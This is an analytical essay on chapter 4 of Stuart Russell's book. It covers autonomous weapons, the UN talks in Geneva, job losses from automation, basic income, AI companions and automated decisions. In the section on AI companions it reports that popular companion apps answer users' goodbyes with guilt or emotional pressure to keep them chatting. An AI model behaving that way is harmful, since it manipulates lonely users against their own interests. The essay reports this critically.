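In his rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) moved some way towards Russell's position. Insurgents had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones, and he expected larger, more autonomous attacks, eventually with swarms. He still thought it unlikely that such groups would mount attacks on a scale that amounted to mass destruction. He attributed the remaining disagreement to sociology and politics as much as engineering, since both sides agreed on what was technically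 feasible.

### What later wars show

Scharre's doubts about mass production now look mistaken. Ukraine reported making more than two million drones in 2024, and Russia makes them on a similar scale. The simplest attack drones cost about $500, so the $25 million in the film would buy 50,000 of them. But most drones still need a pilot, and the two armies bought them mainly to hit soldiers and vehicles.

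Drones flown by human pilots have still killed many civilians. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on camera. Having a person decide on each attack limits how many attacks are possible, which is the limit Russell cares about, but it did not stop these pilots from attacking civilians.

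The evidence on defences is more evenly divided. Scharre had said that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the drones in the film, and both armies have since hung nets over long stretches of road. Jamming also brings down many drones. Russell doubted that defences could protect everyone, since defending a country with its own drones would mean placing them almost everywhere someone might attack. Nets over supply roads don't protect pedestrians in Kherson. Jamming also gives armies a reason to want autonomy, as Kallenborn pointed out in 2021, because a drone that doesn't need a pilot's signal can keep operating when that signal is jammed.

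Scharre's scepticism about terrorists has held up best. The film's idea that they would get hold of military stock has mattered less than he or Russell might have expected, because armed groups can buy ordinary drones and adapt them. In October 2023 a drone attack that the Syrian government blamed on insurgents killed more than 80 people at a military academy in Homs. But no such group is known to have launched anything close to the film's swarms. Even a state needs more than drones to mount a large surprise attack. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 drones, hidden in lorries, against air bases deep inside Russia. By Ukraine's account each drone had its own pilot and the preparations took a year and a half. Autonomous drones would have removed the need for pilots, but Ukraine would still have needed the lorries and the planning.

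The progress of autonomy itself is harder to judge. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had hunted down retreating soldiers in 2020 with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, and that these weapons could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not say whether a Kargu had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. In Ukraine, software on some drones steers the last stretch of an attack after the pilot has picked the target. In November 2026 an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed.

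As Russell expected, the wars have involved enormous numbers of cheap, selective weapons. His central claim remains untested because these weapons had human pilots.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Separate protocols contain its rules on particular weapons and bind only the states that join them. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it. But the parties decide by consensus, so in practice each of them has a veto.

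A group of government experts began work in 2024 on "elements" of a possible agreement and adopted them on 4 September 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The experts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, which probably leaves out most of the software in use in Ukraine. Under the elements, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The limit on scale comes closest to Russell's concern, but it specifies no number. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the experts had agreed on no prohibitions. It wants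 bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

By then more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of these elements, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals before it.

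| Proposal | What it would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise with majority support | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted text | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

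The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the experts were only to formulate elements, but it does not commit any state to a treaty. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding, and any state can block that recommendation too.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) and *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) blame Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reports that both countries weakened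 the text during the week, but that it was Russia that refused early on Saturday to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia's refusal was consistent with the American position paper, which argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The United States openly opposed a binding outcome, but did not have to cast the last veto because Russia refused.

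Russell predicted much of this in December 2017, when he named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct the talks. He also put the chance of a ban within ten years at below 50%, and that period will end before the experts report.

Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to make one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty could include the ban on targeting people that the Red Cross wants. But Russell's argument depends on preventing large stockpiles, and some of the states most likely to produce the weapons voted no in October. The landmine treaty is also a weaker model than it was, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

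### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a supplier to the US Defense Department, refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, though it said it had no plans for either use. Lawful purposes could include autonomous weapons, because American policy does not ban them. It requires designs that leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

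Dario Amodei refused the department's terms in February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

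Amodei objected to autonomous weapons for a different reason than Russell. He said that current AI was not reliable enough to run them, but that they might one day be critical to national defence. Russell had told Crowder that a slaughterbot that worked half the time would be good enough for an attacker. As models become more reliable, Amodei's reason for refusing gets weaker and the weapons Russell wants to ban become easier to build.

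## Job loss and machines in human roles

Russell objects to autonomous weapons because they do not need people to operate them, and employers want machines for much the same reason. In the rest of chapter 4 (pp. 113–131), he argues that machines take over routine physical and mental work, leaving people with interpersonal services, whose value lies in one person dealing with another. Machines that imitate people then threaten that work too. "Misuse" is a loose word for this, since employers who buy cheaper machines mean no harm, and the damage comes from many such purchases combined.

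### The house painter's brush

Russell uses house painting to explain how automation affects jobs, with the width of the brush representing the level of technology (pp. 114–116). With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of person-years, so nobody hires a painter. With a brush one millimetre wide, a few painters find work on palace murals. At ten centimetres, ordinary homeowners can afford to have their houses painted, and thousands of painters find jobs. Rollers and spray guns lower the price further, but by then most people who want a painted house have one, so employment starts to fall. Once one person can manage a hundred painting robots, very few painters are left.

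The mathematics comes from the economist James Bessen, whom Russell credits in an endnote. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Bessen assumes that competition makes prices fall in step with productivity. If each worker produces *a* units and earns a wage *w*, the price is *w*/*a*, and the number of workers is demand at that price divided by *a*. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If *e* is constant, employment varies as *a*^(*e* − 1). If productivity doubles, the price halves. When *e* is 2, demand then quadruples and employment doubles. When *e* is 0.5, demand rises by 41 per cent, and the industry needs 29 per cent fewer workers.

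Employment rises and then falls because *e* shrinks as the price drops. For example, suppose there are 1,000 homeowners, and the most each would pay for a year's painting varies evenly from nothing to $10,000. In Bessen's simplest model the whole price goes on wages, so the number of jobs is total spending divided by the wage, which is $50,000 here.

| Price | Houses painted | Total spending | Painters employed |
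| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9,000 | 100 | $900,000 | 18 |
| $5,000 | 500 | $2,500,000 | 50 |
| $1,000 | 900 | $900,000 | 18 |

Real industries have followed this path. In the nineteenth century American cotton workers became nearly thirty times as productive, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. In 1958 the industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers, but by 2011 it had 16,000, though Bessen attributes some of the loss to trade.

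Russell goes further than Bessen in saying that most industries will eventually reach the far right of the curve (p. 116). Bessen models machines that help a worker produce more, and he thinks machines seldom replace the worker completely. The curve also doesn't show how many new industries will start at the left, where better technology creates jobs.

### Compensation effects and the horses

Economists who expect automation to leave enough work point to compensation effects, in which a machine that removes jobs in one place creates them elsewhere. Russell lists three (pp. 116–117). First, someone has to build the painting robots, though he argues that this takes fewer people than the robots replace, because otherwise painting by robot would cost more than painting by hand. Second, cheaper painting brings in more customers. Third, people who spend less on painting have more to spend on other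 things.

Russell calls attempts to measure these effects inconclusive, and Liu et al. (2025), in the *Brookings Papers*, still describe the net effect of labour-saving technology as ambiguous. But Russell also quotes a much stronger claim, that over 40 years jobs had fallen "in every single industry" that used technology to raise productivity (p. 116). The quotation comes from Eduardo Porter's *New York Times* article about a study by David Autor and Anna Salomons. Russell leaves out the next sentence, in which Porter says that other industries "picked up the slack". Wilbanks Partners' *Important early warning signs for social unrest* reproduces both sentences.

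The study's findings on jobs are more positive than either sentence suggests. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) followed 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. On average, productivity growth reduced employment in the industry where it happened by about 8 per cent over the whole period. But that industry's customers got cheaper supplies and hired more people, and higher incomes raised demand everywhere. Adding up all the effects, Autor and Salomons estimated that productivity growth had increased total employment by about 18 log points, or nearly 20 per cent.

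Workers' share of income did not recover in the same way. Autor and Salomons estimated that productivity growth had cut it by about 6 percentage points, from an average of about 67 per cent, with no offsetting gain in other industries. This supports Russell's other claim, that automation tends to move income from workers to the owners of machines (p. 117). But the study covers productivity growth from every source, not just automation, and its data end long before modern AI.

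Pessimists reply that this time machines will do the new jobs as well. Russell borrows Max Tegmark's illustration of two horses discussing the combustion engine in 1900, one of which is confident that horses will find new jobs (p. 114). Most horses became pet food, because an engine cost less than a horse's upkeep. The standard economic answer is comparative advantage. Even if machines do everything better, people can still find work where their disadvantage is smallest, as long as there are not enough machines to do everything. But that work may not pay enough to live on. Russell quotes the economist Larry Summers making this point about some kinds of labour (p. 120).

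The comparison with horses leaves out who owns the machines and how governments tax them, which heavily affect what happens to people whose labour is worth little. Unlike horses, people can vote, own shares and claim pensions.

### How the forecasts turned out

Russell supports the argument with official American forecasts for particular jobs, which ran to 2026 (pp. 118–119).

| Occupation | Jobs in 2016 | Forecast for 2026 | Later count |
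| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank tellers | 502,700 | 460,900 | 339,200 (2025) |
| Insurance underwriters | 104,100 | about 98,700 | 125,500 (2023) |

Tellers lost nearly four times as many jobs as the forecast had predicted, a year before the forecast period ended. Russell had overstated the earlier decline as about 100,000 jobs between 2010 and 2016. The 2010 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 560,000 jobs, so the loss was closer to 57,000. Teller employment fits the painter's curve fairly well. Rieley (2018), in *In the money*, notes that it grew by 11.6 per cent from 1997 to 2007, when cash machines were already widespread. The bureau's current *Tellers* page attributes the past growth to new branches and the present decline largely to online banking, which leads banks to close branches. The bureau expects the number of jobs to fall by another 13 per cent by 2035.

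The number of underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant, rose despite a forecast fall. Russell gives the forecast as a 13 per cent fall per head of population, while Rieley (2018), in *Big data adds up to opportunities in math careers*, gives it as a 5.2 per cent fall in the number of jobs. *Job Outlook for Insurance Underwriters* reproduces the official handbook's figure of 104,100 for 2016, and a later edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters* gives 125,500. A separate official survey also points to growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2017* lists 89,910 underwriters across all industries, and the bureau's 2025 figures show 97,600 in the insurance industry alone. Software that approves routine applications, the kind of technology Russell had in mind, did not shrink the profession.

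His example of shop cashiers has held up better. Deming, Ong and Larry Summers, whom Russell quotes, reported in 2024 that retail sales employment had fallen by 25 per cent in a decade, probably because of online shopping. Lorry driving, which Russell calls the prime example in the media, has changed more slowly than he expected. He thought the long-haul part of each journey would "soon" be autonomous and cited Amazon's use of lorries from Embark. Embark collapsed in 2023, and the first regular driverless freight runs on American motorways began only in 2025.

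### Studies of AI and employment

Russell also expected machines to take over routine programming, because any job a company can outsource has already been broken into tasks that software could do (p. 119). The best evidence for this so far concerns young workers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, whose earlier work Russell cites, and two Stanford colleagues published an analysis of payroll records for millions of Americans. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of software developers in that age group had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Another 2025 study, by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger at Harvard, used CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000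 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI reduced their junior staff relative to other firms, mostly by hiring less rather than dismissing people.

Other studies find almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots had spread quickly and saved users about 3 per cent of their time, but had no measurable effect on pay or hours. The data ruled out average effects of more than about 2 per cent. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab reported that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released. In February 2026 Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80 per cent said that AI had not affected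 employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three.

These findings are compatible, because a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties barely changes an average over workers of all ages, and it appears in firms' hiring of beginners long before it appears in unemployment. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic may also explain part of the fall. Most of the data are from 2025 or earlier, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, so the small average effects are a poor guide to the next few years.

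Official forecasters do not expect mass unemployment. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that American employment would grow by 3.1 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 13 per cent in the previous decade. It expected most of the job losses to be in retail, and also forecast a decline in underwriters. It expected most of the new jobs to be in professional services and in health care and social assistance. Health care and social assistance include much of the work that Russell thinks people will be left with.

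### Basic income and the art of life

Russell writes that retraining everyone as a data scientist or robot engineer will not work, because the world may need five or ten million such workers and about a billion jobs are at risk (p. 120). He compares data science to a tiny lifeboat for a giant cruise ship. The comparison came out of a conversation with the head of Singapore's Public Service Division, who agreed with him about the world as a whole but pointed out that Singapore was small enough to fit in the lifeboat (p. 310).

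He turns instead to John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that technology would free people from economic need and leave them with the problem of how to use their freedom. Keynes's modern followers usually support a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult whether or not they work, which governments would fund from value-added tax or taxes on capital (p. 121). Russell doubts the psychology behind this proposal. Keynes distinguished people who strive from people who simply enjoy things, and Russell says basic income assumes the great majority are of the second kind. He thinks striving and enjoyment often go together, and gives the example that climbing Everest is different from reaching the top by helicopter.

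This is a little unfair to basic income, which stops nobody from striving. As Russell himself says, people who want more money can go on working. Supporters do have to assume that people without paid work will find something else worth doing, and cash experiments offer only weak evidence on this. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a control group and spent much of the extra time on leisure. In a German trial, 122 people who received €1,200 a month for three years worked as much as before and were more satisfied with their lives. But the payments were temporary and the people around the recipients still had jobs, so neither trial resembles a society in which work is scarce.

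Russell envisages an economy in which most people supply interpersonal services, as therapists, tutors, coaches, companions and carers (pp. 122–124). The difficulty is pay. He argues that childcare is badly paid partly because nobody really knows how to do it well. He contrasts the bored teenagers whom parents hire to look after their children with orthopaedic surgeons, who can draw on centuries of research into the body. He wants a comparable science of the mind and of happiness, and new professions based on it, such as "life architects" who would help people plan their lives. He says this science will take decades to build and regrets that nobody started long ago.

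Better knowledge would probably raise some wages, but it is only part of the reason surgeons are rich. Licensing also limits their numbers, and insurers or governments pay most of the bill. A carer can look after only a few children at once, and the parents have to pay out of their own earnings. If most people earned a living by looking after one another, much of the money would still have to come from the owners of the machines, through their spending or their taxes. Russell's plan may therefore also need something like a basic income.

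In his *Church Times* review of the book, Mark Vernon quotes Russell's statement that people "will need to become good at being human" and objects that there is "little sense of what that could entail". Vernon is a psychotherapist, the first profession on Russell's list. He complains that the science behind AI reduces intelligence to decision-making and leaves out the imagination of Jane Austen or Bach. Russell could reply that he is asking for research because the answers are missing. But he also writes that happiness should be "an engineering discipline" (p. 123), and engineers need something to measure. His own objections to scoring citizens would apply to any such measure, and he does not discuss how to meet them.

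### Machines that resemble people

The expectation that work will move towards personal services has respectable support in economics. Autor and Salomons cite research, going back to William Baumol in the 1960s, showing that labour moves from industries where technology advances quickly to those where it advances slowly, provided their products are not close substitutes. A machine that could pass for a companion or a therapist would be a close substitute for a human one, so the last part of the chapter matters to the argument about jobs.

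Russell thinks people have a natural advantage in such work, because they know from experience what it is like to hit a thumb with a hammer or to love someone who does not love them back (p. 124). But human appearances easily fool them. He writes that a lifelike robot would be harder to switch off than a grey box, even if the box complained. He worries most about small children in the care of something that looks human and seems to love them but does not (p. 125). In a 2018 German experiment, which did not test a grey box for comparison, a small humanoid robot begged 43 people not to switch it off, and 13 of them left it on.

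He also argues that there is "no good reason" for robots to have a human shape (p. 126). Two legs are less stable than four, and he suggests something like a centaur, with four legs and two arms. Manufacturers have disagreed, mainly because factories, stairs and tools already suit human bodies. By November 2025, robots from the company Figure had spent months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. This is weak support for the human shape, because a machine that stands at one spot on a level floor hardly needs legs. Figure's robot also doesn't raise Russell's worry about deception, since it has a blank black panel instead of a face and nobody would mistake it for a human.

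Russell feared machines that imitate people, and chatbots now do so without a body. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity, 72 per cent of teenagers said they had used an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. Such chatbots can help people. In experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a trial, researchers at Dartmouth College gave 106 adults a therapy chatbot for four weeks. Symptoms among those with depression fell by 51 per cent on average, considerably more than in a comparison group on a waiting list. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

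Long-term use looks less encouraging. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Whichever version they had, people who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and saw less of other people. The participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. De Freitas also found that several popular companion apps respond to more than a third of goodbyes with guilt or other emotional pressure to stay. Russell's argument about dishonesty fits that behaviour better than any factory robot. His economic worry, that imitation people will undercut real ones, is also more pressing for therapists and tutors than it was in 2019, because software can serve another client at almost no cost.

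### Machines with authority over people

Russell illustrates the next danger with a scene from the film *Elysium*, in which a man tries to explain himself to a robot parole officer that extends his sentence and criticises his attitude (p. 127). He sees two insults to human dignity here. First, people lose their say in decisions about them, and the extreme case is a weapon that decides to kill. Second, even if we regard the machine as only carrying out its designers' wishes, those designers did not think each person's circumstances worth a human being's time. He suspects this is the start of a division between an elite served by people and an underclass served and controlled by machines.

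The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Russell says the law forbids such decisions, but Article 22 makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that other laws authorise. In 2019 he could not say how much effect the law would have, or how courts would interpret the duty to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". He feared that a consumer might receive only a description of a deep learning algorithm (pp. 128–129).

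The EU's Court of Justice has since answered much of this. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from Germany's main credit agency. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise, companies could have avoided Article 22 by splitting the work between them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a telephone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the credit agency had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator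 or court, which decides what the customer may see.

The rulings deal well with Russell's first insult, because a person who knows the reasons for a decision can contest it. They do less about the second, because an employee who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day gives little thought to each person's circumstances. A Dutch appeal court recognised this in 2023, when it found that the human checks Uber made before cutting off certain drivers were little more than symbolic.

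One reason for concern about automated decisions is algorithmic bias, which Russell traces mainly to the data that systems learn from (pp. 128–130). Software can satisfy any one of several reasonable definitions of fairness, but in general it cannot satisfy all of them at once. If two groups repay loans at different rates, for example, a lender using a score that is equally accurate for both will usually turn away a larger share of the reliable borrowers in one group than in the other. Someone has to choose between the definitions on grounds other than mathematics.

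Russell then turns from decisions about individuals to the running of whole organisations. Airlines first used computers to help with timetables and now let them reroute planes and rebook passengers when something goes wrong. This helps passengers until the system fails and nobody understands it well enough to take over (p. 130). He gives the "flash crash" of May 2010 as an example and says the only solution was to shut down the New York Stock Exchange, but the exchange actually stayed open. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading in Chicago stopped the fall, so the example also shows that a simple safeguard can work when people are too slow.

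Russell's last case is the warehouse worker who takes her directions from algorithms. Because robots bring her the storage bins, she produces more than her predecessors, but she understands and controls less of the work. He expects her job to disappear (p. 131). Amazon said in July 2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses. In October the *New York Times* reported on internal documents in which the company's robotics team hoped to avoid more than 600,000 hires in the United States by 2033, while selling twice as many goods. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.
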